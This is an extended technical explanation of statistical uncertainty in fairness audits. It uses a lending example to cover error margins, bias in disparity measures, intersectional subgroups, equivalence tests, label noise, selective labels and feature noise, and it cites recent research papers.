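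*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes a "fairness disagreement index" for how much fairness measures contradict each other. The paper rescales the Wasserstein distance and other measures, such as the gap in accuracy, then averages the differences between them. A high value is a useful warning against relying on one measure. But the rescaling uses each measure's own lowest and highest values, so a trivial range of differences can look as large as a serious one.

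The method of estimation can matter as much as the choice of measure. For models that predict a quantity, such as income, some researchers train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a given prediction is in one group than in the other, and build a fairness measure from those estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compared five classifiers on synthetic data. The fairness rankings from two closely related classifiers had a correlation of −0.35. Capping the estimated probabilities at 0.99 raised the correlation to 0.95, so a few extreme values had caused most of the difference.

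ABCC avoids that problem because it is computed directly from the cumulative curves, but it is still an estimate from a sample. It can't fall below zero, and chance differences push it up, so a test on 200 people would almost always show some distance between two groups even if their underlying distributions were identical.

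## Putting error margins on fairness scores

The lender's fairness scores come from one sample of 1,200 applicants. An error margin shows how far the rates in that sample could plausibly be from the true rates among everyone who might apply.

### Intervals for a gap and a ratio

The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For a rate $p$ among $n$ people, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, but the test included 500 repayers from group A and only 100 from group B, so the standard errors are 0.018 and 0.040. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

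$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.044$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the gap is 0 ± 0.086. Group B's true positive rate could be almost nine percentage points below or above group A's. If the lender repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Testing a million more repayers from group A would only reduce the margin to ±0.078. To halve the margin without enlarging group A's sample, the lender would need 1,000 repayers from group B, ten times as many as it has.

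For a ratio, it is easier to work with logarithms, because 0.5 and 2 are then equally far from 1. With approval rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the interval for the ratio $R$ is

$$\exp\left(\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_A}{n_A\,p_A} + \frac{1-p_B}{n_B\,p_B}}\right)$$

The interval is calculated with the delta method, a standard approximation for functions of estimates. In the lending example, the ratio is 1.0 and the interval is 0.86 to 1.16, so even the low end passes the four-fifths test. If group B had only 40 applicants and the same approval rate, the ratio would still be 1.0, but the interval would be 0.73 to 1.37. Because the low end would be below 0.8, a perfect score would not rule out a model that fails the test.

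These formulas are unreliable for very small groups and for rates near 0 or 1. If all 20 repayers in a group get loans, they give a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, gives a range of 84% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses this interval for rates such as accuracy.

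The bootstrap estimates an error margin by resampling the test data instead of using a formula. The auditor draws 1,000 people at random from group A's test records and 200 from group B's, putting each record back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates the fairness measure, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for a vendor's early-warning system, used 5,000 resamples for each rate. The intervals mattered most for people of unknown gender, because the test set had only 42 of them. The models stayed fixed, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test cases, and retraining on different data would add uncertainty.

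### Why noise makes groups look more unequal

A signed gap is as likely to be too high as too low, but many audits report the absolute gap, where errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If the true gap in the lending example is zero, signed estimates from repeated samples average zero, while absolute estimates average about 0.035, or 0.073 with 40 people in group B. The overestimate is larger for equalised odds because auditors report the larger of two gaps, which averages 0.049 even with 200 people in group B and a model that treats the groups identically.

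The problem grows with the number of groups. If ten groups each have 100 repayers and a true positive rate of exactly 0.8, the highest and lowest observed rates will still differ by about 0.12 on average.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise disparities across many groups, including the difference between the best and worst group, the average deviation from the mean, and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model might therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true variation is the same. A company that trusts such a figure may give up accuracy to remove a disparity that doesn't exist.

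The variance has the advantage that the error is known exactly. Let $Y_k$ be the observed rate in group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true rate and $\sigma_k$ the standard error, with $K$ groups in total. On average,

$$E[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. If the result is negative, the estimate becomes zero.

Suppose four groups have 25 repayers each, and the model approves 18, 19, 21 and 22 of them. The approval rates range from 0.72 to 0.88, with a variance of 0.0053. The average squared standard error is larger, at 0.0062, so the corrected variance is zero. Noise alone could explain the 16-point spread. If each group had 250 repayers at the same approval rates, the average squared standard error would be 0.0006 and the corrected variance 0.0047, so most of the spread would be real.

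It might seem that bootstrapping would take care of this, but it makes the bias worse. The observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise, and every resample adds another. In the four small groups, the variance within a resample averages about 0.0116. Subtracting the noise once leaves about 0.0056, which is close to the uncorrected figure. Lum and colleagues therefore derived a "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts the average of the following quantity from the variance in each resample, where $q_k$ is the group's rate in that resample and $n_k$ its size:

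$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{n_k}$$

To test it, they ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 people in 100 groups and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
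| Different true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated every group identically, the ordinary bootstrap never produced an interval that included zero disparity. With only two groups, a bootstrap interval for the absolute gap also almost never reaches zero, so auditors should bootstrap the signed gap.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. On the Adult census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate varied by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The rates may still differ, since the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set and the smallest age group 0.1%, and a real disparity could easily go undetected in so little data.

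Distribution-level measures have the same upward bias. One such measure, ABCC, is the area between the groups' cumulative curves. If everyone in the lending example had group A's score distribution, ABCC would be zero in the population, but it would average about 0.017 in samples of 1,000 and 200, and about 0.035 with only 40 people in group B. The observed value of 0.10 is well above both, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

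Chance is a better explanation for the lending example's ABROCA, the area between the groups' ROC curves. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* simulated two groups with identical true curves and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 95% of the simulated values fell in a range that started at 0.03, so a researcher could confidently conclude that a fair model was biased. The lending example's ABROCA is 0.05, equal to the difference between the AUCs. The 95% margin on that difference is about ±0.06, so the lender can't rule out that the model ranks both groups equally well.

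No standard distribution fits ABROCA, so *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* proposes a randomisation test. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, calculates ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the result exceeds the value for the real labels. The same approach would work for ABCC. The test limits false alarms, but it can still miss real differences when there is too little data. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in AUC only if the difference was at least 0.1. When one group made up 90% of the sample, the chance stayed low even with 2,000 cases.

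Calibration error has this problem too. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual estimates depend heavily on sample size, which distorts comparisons between large and small groups, so it proposes a less biased estimate.

### Subgroups hidden by an average

A broad group can pass while part of it fares badly. Suppose the lender divides its 600 repayers by sex as well as by group:

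| Repayers approved | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 207/250 = 0.83 | 33/50 = 0.66 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| Men | 193/250 = 0.77 | 47/50 = 0.94 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| Everyone | 400/500 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 480/600 = 0.80 |

Groups A and B have equal rates, and so do women and men, but the model rejects a third of the women in group B who would repay. Michael Kearns and others named this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

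Checking every combination of attributes leaves fewer people in each subgroup, which widens the error margins. The true positive rate for women in group B has a margin of ±0.13. Dividing these women into two equal age bands would widen it to about ±0.19 for a band with the same rate. The number of subgroups also grows quickly, since $n$ yes-or-no attributes produce $2^n$ of them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups in a plausible European audit covering characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and nationality. If an auditor tested each one separately at the 5% level, about 130 would fail by chance alone.

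Multiple testing matters even in the lender's small table. If the true rate for women in group B were 0.8, the chance of seeing 33 or fewer approvals out of 50 would be 1.4%. But an auditor who checked all four subgroups and then picked the worst had four chances to find such a result, so the appropriate figure is closer to 6%.

Kearns and his co-authors dealt with small subgroups by multiplying each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population. Women in group B make up a twelfth of the repayers, so their 14-point shortfall from the overall rate counts as only 0.012. They used this weighting because no auditor can estimate a rate accurately from a handful of people. Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weighting lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model can never fail the check because of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if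 it is always wrong about that group's members. The weighting can also discourage data collection. A 70-point disparity counts as 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the records and 0.014 if it makes up 2%, so collecting more records from the group could turn a pass into a failure.

Auditors must also decide how to summarise the differences between subgroups. Most report the worst gap, but Monnier and colleagues show that using a different summary can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might have true positive rates of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.64 in four subgroups, and another 0.87, 0.87, 0.73 and 0.73. The second model has the smaller gap between best and worst (0.14 against 0.16), but the first has the smaller average deviation from the mean (0.06 against 0.07). Someone who cares most about the worst-treated subgroup might still choose the second model, though the error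 margins may be too wide for the choice to be meaningful.

In very small subgroups, the chance of passing a fairness test can rise and fall as the sample grows, because approvals come in whole numbers. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "jaggedness". Suppose group A's approval rate is 50% and another group has the same true rate. The second group passes the four-fifths test if the model approves at least 40% of its sample. A sample of four people passes 69% of the time, a sample of five 81%, and a sample of six 66%. The sample of five passes most often because two approvals are exactly 40%, while in a sample of four or six the model has to approve half.

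Some measures may be undefined. A subgroup in which nobody repaid has no true positive rate, and software that silently replaces the missing value with zero will report a huge disparity. Five people can be divided among true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in 56 ways, if only the number in each category matters, and six of these leave the true positive rate undefined.

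### Borrowing information from other groups

Combining a small subgroup's estimate with information about everyone else can make it more stable. Bayesian methods do this with a prior, a set of assumptions that influences the estimate less as the amount of data grows. Briscoe and colleagues propose a simple version called cross-prior smoothing. It adds $\lambda$ imaginary people to the subgroup, with the same mix of correct and incorrect decisions as the people outside it.

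With $\lambda = 20$, the 100 women in group B gain 20 imaginary applicants. About eight of these are repayers the model approved, and two are repayers it rejected. The women's true positive rate rises from 0.66 to 0.69. In a subgroup of ten people where the model approved three of five repayers, the rate would rise much more, from 0.60 to 0.74.

Briscoe and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data and on recent American census records. They repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 people from each group and compared the estimates with the rates for the full group. Smoothing reduced the average squared error for all 15 measures tested.

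However, smoothing assumes that the subgroup's rate is close to everyone else's, which is what the audit is meant to test. If the model treats the subgroup worse, smoothing hides part of the disparity by pulling the two rates together. The bias is roughly proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda+n)$, so it is largest in the smallest subgroups, where a hidden disparity is hardest to find by other means. Briscoe and colleagues recommend values of $\lambda$ between 5 and 20 and a reference group of at least 100 people. An auditor who uses smoothing should report the raw rate and the number of people next to the smoothed rate.

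### Conclusions that change with the sample

Researchers often compare methods by cross-validation. In the 10-fold version, they divide the data into ten parts, train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, repeated the procedure with 10,000 random divisions of the German credit data to compare methods for making models fairer, with age as the protected attribute.

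In one comparison, one method was more accurate and the other fairer in 80% of the data divisions. In another 15%, the usually fairer method was better on accuracy, fairness or both, and worse on neither. In 4%, the same was true of the usually more accurate method. A researcher who ran cross-validation once could have reported any of these results without making a mistake.

Barrainkua and colleagues try to estimate those probabilities from a single run. For each group, they count the true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, and add one to each count as a weak prior. They then draw many plausible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution and calculate accuracy and fairness for each set. They treat scores that differ by 0.01 or less as practically equal.

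The ten sets of results are correlated because the models share most of their training data, so treating them as independent would make the estimates look too precise. If the correlation between any two sets is $\rho$, the method divides the total counts from the $K$ parts by $1+(K-1)\rho$. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the effective sample size is a little over half the total count.

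The most severe test used a split of the data that pointed to a conclusion that held only 4% of the time, while the usual conclusion held 80% of the time. The two versions of the method estimated the correlation differently. One gave the rare conclusion a probability of 22% and the usual one 64%, and the other gave them 31% and 56%. These estimates are still some way from the true frequencies, but they would keep a reader from mistaking a fluke for a firm result.

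Language models have shown similar instability. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained 200 models on samples of 10,000 to 120,000 short biographies to predict people's occupations. In most of the smaller samples, the model recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but in some it recognised female surgeons more often. Even with a sample of 10,000, the model labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, about 30 of them correctly.

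The gap in how often the models predicted "surgeon", correctly or not, was more stable, so Jourdan and colleagues recommend that measure for small samples. However, it was stable partly because the models predicted "surgeon" for little more than 1% of people, which left the gap little room to vary. It also doesn't measure whether the models recognise actual surgeons equally well.

When the interval around a fairness gap contains the limit for an acceptable gap, a small technical change can be enough to reverse the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a limit of 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Most of the difference between the two groups came from simple models of tabular data, and the researchers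 decided to compare the groups only after seeing the results, so the numbers may not generalise.

### Models trained to meet a fairness target

Some methods build a fairness limit into training. The software looks for the most accurate model whose unfairness stays below a target $r$, and developers usually report the result as though the model met the target exactly. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) examines how much uncertainty this kind of reporting leaves out.

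Their models use sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, together with ordinary features. They first remove from the ordinary features anything that a linear formula could predict from the sensitive attributes, so that the sensitive attributes' influence appears only in their own coefficients, $\alpha$. A penalty then shrinks those coefficients. For a model that predicts a quantity, unfairness is the share of the variation in the predictions that comes from the sensitive attributes:

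$$R_S^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(S^T\alpha)}{\text{Var}(S^T\alpha) + \text{Var}(\hat U^T\beta)} \le r$$

where $S$ contains the sensitive attributes, $\hat U$ what remains of the ordinary features, and $\beta$ the coefficients of $\hat U$. If $r = 0$, the predictions are uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes. This is usually weaker than demographic parity, because two things can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For yes-or-no outcomes, Panero and colleagues use a similar measure based on how well the model fits the data.

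To find out how often a procedure misses its target, they propose a nested bootstrap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from all the data and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Draw another bootstrap sample from the training part and fit a model with the required fairness target.
3. Measure that model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return to step 1 and start again with a new sample.

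The outer loop captures differences between datasets, and the inner loop captures uncertainty in fitting the model. This covers more than the bootstrap in *Fairness Theatre*, which left the models unchanged. The output is a distribution of unfairness and accuracy, so an organisation can penalise models above the limit more heavily than models below it. However, a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, so the same person can end up in both the training and validation parts, which would make the model look better than it is. Keeping duplicates together when splitting the sample would avoid this.

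Panero and colleagues also used simulations to check bootstrap intervals for the coefficients of the sensitive attributes. An accurate 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. These results concern the coefficients, not the unfairness measure itself.

| Method | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 89–94% | 94–96% |
| Double bootstrap | Higher, up to 97% | 90–93% |
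| Residual bootstrap | 100% | Not applicable |

An auditor can't assume that the most sophisticated bootstrap will give reliable error margins. The double bootstrap uses a second round of resampling to estimate and correct the bias of the first. In linear regression, it improved coverage but made the intervals about 60% longer. In logistic regression, its intervals were longer than the ordinary bootstrap's and still missed the right value more often. The residual bootstrap, which resamples the model's errors instead of people, produced intervals that always contained the right value, but only because they were about 20 times too long. This is partly because the fairness penalty leaves patterns in the errors that the method assumes are absent.

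A Bayesian version of the model gives the probability that a fitted model exceeds its unfairness target, given the data. In simulations this probability was more than one half, and in some cases the plausible values included models 50% less fair than the target. The software had met the target exactly, but only for its single best estimate of the coefficients. The unfairness measure responds to errors in those estimates much as an absolute gap does, so averaging over the plausible coefficients gives a higher value. Developers who need to stay under a legal limit therefore have to aim below it, by a margin that depends on the data.

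The researchers then applied both approaches to real data. They used linear regression to predict the grades of 20,800 American law students, and the intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring targets. The intervals were too wide for that in the COMPAS data on 5,855 defendants. Models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 had very different point estimates but overlapping intervals, so a regulator who insisted on the stricter target might get a model that nobody could distinguish from the laxer one.

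Checking whether the intervals overlap is a rough test, because both models come from the same data and their errors tend to move together. An interval for the difference between the models would be more sensitive. Raising the target might also change little because, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, the limit exceeds the unfairness already in the data and stops having any effect.

Panero and colleagues warn against tightening the target until the sensitive attributes are no longer statistically significant, because the penalty can shrink the intervals as fast as the coefficients. They also point out that the two approaches suit different questions. A regulator who wants to know whether a procedure usually produces compliant models needs the bootstrap, while an analyst checking whether one particular model complies needs the Bayesian result.

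### "No gap detected" and "gap shown to be small"

An interval that includes zero means the test didn't detect a gap, but some methods treat that as proof of fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), for example, certifies a model if the intervals for its disparities contain zero. Under that rule, a lender with 40 applicants from group B is more likely to pass than one with 200, only because its interval is wider.

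To show that a gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. It starts by choosing a tolerance, say 0.1, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The model passes only if the data rule out both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. Detecting a gap and showing that it is small are separate questions, so there are four possible results:

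| People in A and B | Approval rates | Gap, with 90% interval | Gap detected at the 5% level? | Shown to be below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 200 | 50% and 50% | 0 ± 0.064 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 and 40 | 50% and 50% | 0 ± 0.133 | No | No |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.01 ± 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 and 200 | 50% and 35% | 0.15 ± 0.061 | Yes | No |

Both versions of the lending example have a gap of zero, but the original passes and the version with 40 people doesn't. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant but well within the tolerance. The test doesn't determine what tolerance is acceptable, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

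Himmelreich and colleagues describe the same choice as one between an optimist and a pessimist. They ask whether the model performs well enough for each group, rather than how the groups compare. The optimist passes a model unless the data show that some group falls below the standard, while the pessimist passes it only if the data show that every group meets the standard. If the lender requires a true positive rate of 0.7, the model's rate of 0.66 for women in group B, with a 90% interval of 0.55 to 0.77, satisfies the optimist but not the pessimist. The optimist's rule gives a company a reason not to collect more data, since more data might reveal a failure. In experiments with standard datasets this rarely happened, because extra training data also tended to improve the models.

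The pessimist's rule will fail many models for small groups because there is too little data, so it helps to have a third verdict. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a subgroup "unresolved" and reporting its size, its interval and the smallest gap that the test could reliably have detected. In the lending example, a true positive gap would have to be about 0.12 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 0.26 with 40 people in group B. Ferrara calls the inconclusive range a "no-power zone", and uses standard-error tests for large groups and Bayesian ones for small groups. An auditor who can't get more data can still look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff apply its decisions.

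*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to fix a model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. The decision depends on the size of the fairness gap, its uncertainty, the subgroup's size and the cost of acting or waiting. In simulations, the method reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. That reduction depends on the costs Fan and Wang assigned to false alarms and missed disparities, which each organisation would have to set for itself.

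These intervals measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of records. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, every bootstrap sample will repeat the errors, and collecting more records of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

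## Checking labels, features and missing values behind a passing score

An auditor calculates every fairness measure from records, so errors in the records carry over into the measure. In the lending example, the recorded true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in group B whom the lender recorded as defaulters had actually repaid. Perhaps they fell behind and later cleared the debt through a collection agency that never told the lender. The model approved 5 of them. Group B then has 120 repayers, of whom the model approved 85, so its actual true positive rate is 85/120, or 0.71. The actual gap between the groups is nine percentage points, but the lender reports zero. The actual gap is also just outside the error margin of ±0.086.

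Errors like these can easily cluster among rejected applicants. If the training data contain the same mistakes, the model learns to give low scores to people who resemble the mislabelled applicants. When it rejects such people in the test data, the wrong labels make the rejections look correct.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

The effect of label noise, or errors in the recorded outcomes, depends on whose records are wrong. Suppose the 20 errors had instead fallen at random among group B's repayers. The model would approve about 16 of the mislabelled people and reject about 4, since it approves about 80% of other repayers.

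| Group B | As recorded | If the model rejected 15 of the 20 | If the model rejected 4 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With random errors, the recorded true positive rate is correct, but the false positive rate is badly wrong. Non-repayers in group A get loans 20% of the time, compared with only 5% in group B. The approval rate is the same in every column because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

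Liao and Naghizadeh, in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved a similar result for decision rules based on biased labels. They consider a firm whose earlier decision-makers wrongly labelled some qualified members of a disadvantaged group, at random, as unqualified. If the firm sets its thresholds to achieve demographic parity or equal true positive rates on these data, it also achieves them on the correct data, but the same isn't true of equal false positive rates. This is because the people still labelled as qualified are a random sample of the group's qualified members, while those labelled as unqualified now include some qualified people. If the errors instead label some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold on the correct data, but equal true positive rates generally don't.

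Label errors can do harm even when the firm satisfies the criterion. When the labels understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, the firm raises its thresholds for both groups and turns away qualified people in each. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated errors in the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. For a firm aiming for equal false positive rates, the errors increased the real gap in those rates from under 0.01 to 0.04. A firm with no fairness constraint rejected every Black applicant even at fairly low error rates.

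In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) deliberately corrupted labels in 15 datasets to see the effect on 22 kinds of model. Random errors did little damage to the best models. One ensemble of decision trees, designed to resist noise, averaged 85.4% accuracy with clean labels and 84.3% with 30–40% of the labels flipped.

Errors aimed at one subgroup did much more harm. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels they targeted within a subgroup, such as people in poverty, about 7% of all labels changed and the gap in true positive rates grew by 0.216 on average. The models are less fragile than the 7% figure suggests, because the errors were far more common within the subgroup. Checking overall accuracy would not necessarily have revealed the problem. In census data on unemployment, accuracy stayed at about 97% while logistic regression's gap in true positive rates reached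 about 0.79. Fewer than 4% of people in those data were in the rarer class, so a model could misclassify most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

Even random label errors can widen a gap between groups when their base rates differ. Suppose a lender records the wrong outcome for a random 10% of the people in each group. In a group of 1,000 where 100 repay, it would record 90 of them correctly but also list 90 defaulters as repayers, so half the recorded repayers would be wrong. In a group of the same size where 500 repay, only a tenth would be wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that 30% random noise in data on American colleges raised one model's equalised odds gap from 0.065 to 0.124. In hospital data, the same amount of noise slightly reduced the disparity.

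### Why noisy test data can make a model look fairer

Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms with Class and Protected Attribute Noise*, trained three standard classifiers on four datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data. They flipped up to 40% of the labels, the entries for group membership, or both, and repeated each experiment ten times. They measured fairness as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The results look reassuring at first because this average gap stayed roughly level or shrank as they flipped more labels, even though accuracy fell in most of the datasets.

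Vargas and Delgadillo warn that the measure may report fairness where none exists. They added the noise before splitting the data, so the test labels were wrong too, and a short calculation shows why that matters. If half of each group repays and a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, then

$$\text{recorded TPR} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{TPR} + \varepsilon\,\text{FPR}$$

and the recorded false positive rate is the same with TPR and FPR exchanged. Take a model with true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.4 in group B. Both gaps are 0.2. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, the recorded rates are 0.62 and 0.38 in group A, and 0.54 and 0.46 in group B, so both gaps shrink to 0.08 although the model hasn't changed. Training on noisy labels may also have changed the models, but without a clean test set the experiment can't separate the two effects.

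Errors in recorded group membership also hide gaps, because they mix the groups. If the lender recorded the wrong group for 10% of its 1,200 applicants, more than a third of the people listed in group B would belong to group A. An actual gap of 0.10 in true positive rates would appear as about 0.06.

The direction of a change in an error rate can also mislead. Barry, Han and Demartini (2023), in *On the Impact of Data Quality on Image Classification Fairness*, corrupted the labels of one category of image at a time. They expected more false positives for that category but found fewer, because the models predicted it less often. Their groups were categories of image rather than people, but a lower false positive rate in lending could likewise mean that a model now approves fewer applicants from a group.

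### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

An accurate record can still measure the wrong thing. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer who wants to predict how good an employee will be but has only performance reviews to learn from, which are often biased against some groups. A model can look fair when judged by the reviews and still be unfair to good employees who received poor ones. The COMPAS data also use a proxy for reoffending, since the courts know only about reoffending that comes to official attention.

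The lender might count anyone who misses a payment in the first year as a defaulter. If people in group B more often have irregular incomes, more of them will miss a payment and still repay in full. The arithmetic is the same as in the mislabelled example, but checking the files wouldn't help, because the missed payments are real. The lender would need to follow the loans for longer or choose another definition of default.

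Lenders can also influence the outcomes they are trying to predict. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that uses a separate, older model to set interest rates. If that model sets higher rates for one group, people in that group will find it harder to repay. Their higher default rate then seems to justify rejecting more of them.

These problems are common in the data researchers use to study fairness. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets tied to actual decisions and found proxy outcomes in 69% of them, outcomes affected by the decision-maker's other policies in 85%, and unrepresentative selection in 85%. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

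### Outcomes observed only for approved applicants

The lending example has so far assumed that the lender knows who would repay. In practice it usually finds out only about the people it lends to, a problem known as selective labels. Of the 100 people approved in group B, 80 repaid. If an unknown number $u$ of the 100 people it rejected would also have repaid, the true positive rate is

$$\frac{80}{80+u}$$

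Since $u$ could be anything from 0 to 100, the rate could be anything from 0.44 to 1. The same range applies to group A. Without further information, the lender can't check equal opportunity or equalised odds. It can still compare approval rates and the share of approved applicants who repay.

Lenders can avoid the gap in the records by testing a new model only on past borrowers, but the result then applies only to people whom an earlier policy accepted. Suppose group B's 100 recorded repayers are all past borrowers and the new model approves 80 of them, for a true positive rate of 0.80. If the old policy turned away another 50 people who would have repaid, and the new model approves 20 of those, its true positive rate across all 150 people is 100/150, or 0.67.

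Including every applicant may not be enough either. Fawkes and colleagues note that a company known for rejecting women may receive few applications from them, and the women who do apply may be unusual. The company could treat its applicants equally and still appear fair because past discrimination affected who applied. The auditor must decide whether to judge the model on actual applicants or on everyone who might have applied. A lender can fill some of the gaps in its data by approving a few applicants it would normally reject, although that has drawbacks of its own.

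### Noisy features

Features can be wrong as well as outcomes. A payslip may come from an unusually good month, or a credit file may omit a debt. Suppose a model estimates how much applicants can afford to repay from a single noisy feature. Let $z$ be the true amount and $x = z + u$ the recorded one, where $u$ is a random error that averages zero. The line that fits the data best predicts

$$\hat y = \mu + \lambda(x - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(z) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

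where $\mu$ is the overall average. The model moves every recorded value towards that average because extreme values are more likely to contain large errors. Statisticians call this attenuation.

Khani and Liang (2019) proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that attenuation can create unequal errors even if everyone's features are equally noisy and the training data are unlimited. In one of their examples, two-thirds of the people belong to a group with an average of 1 and the rest to a group with an average of 4. The overall average is 2 and $\lambda$ is 8/11. On average, the model predicts 1.27 for the first group and 3.45 for the second, so it overestimates the first by 0.27 and underestimates the second by 0.55.

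The gap in average errors grows with the noise and with the distance between the groups' averages. The gap in squared errors depends mainly on how much the groups differ in spread, and also on their sizes, because the larger group has more influence on the fitted line. When Khani and Liang added noise to real data, disparities increased in predictions of school grades and local crime rates, where the groups had different distributions, but not in predictions of law students' grades, where the groups were similar.

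Including group membership as a feature removes the gap in average errors, because each group then gets its own line. But it also treats similar people differently. In the example above, two people with the same true value would receive predictions 1.8 apart, on average, because they belong to different groups.

If one group's features are noisier and the model can tell the groups apart, it will move that group's predictions further towards the average. This is one possible reason group B's scores bunch together in the lending example.

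Trying to enforce fairness on such data can make matters worse. In *Beyond Blackwell*, Van Rooyen (2026) considers two equally large groups in which half the people repay. The lender sees only a yes-or-no signal of whether each applicant will repay. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time for everyone, the lender can follow it and satisfy equalised odds with a 10% error rate. If the signal is instead always right for group A but wrong 20% of the time for group B, following it still produces 10% errors overall, but the error rates differ between the groups.

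In the second case, let $p_1$ be the chance that the lender approves an applicant with a positive signal and $p_0$ the chance for one with a negative signal. Non-repayers in group A always have a negative signal, so the lender approves them with probability $p_0$. In group B, a fifth of non-repayers have a positive signal, so the probability is $0.8p_0 + 0.2p_1$. Equalised odds requires these probabilities to be equal, which is possible only if $p_0 = p_1$. The lender must then ignore the signal, and its error rate rises to 50%. The same happens at any level of group-targeted noise, however small.

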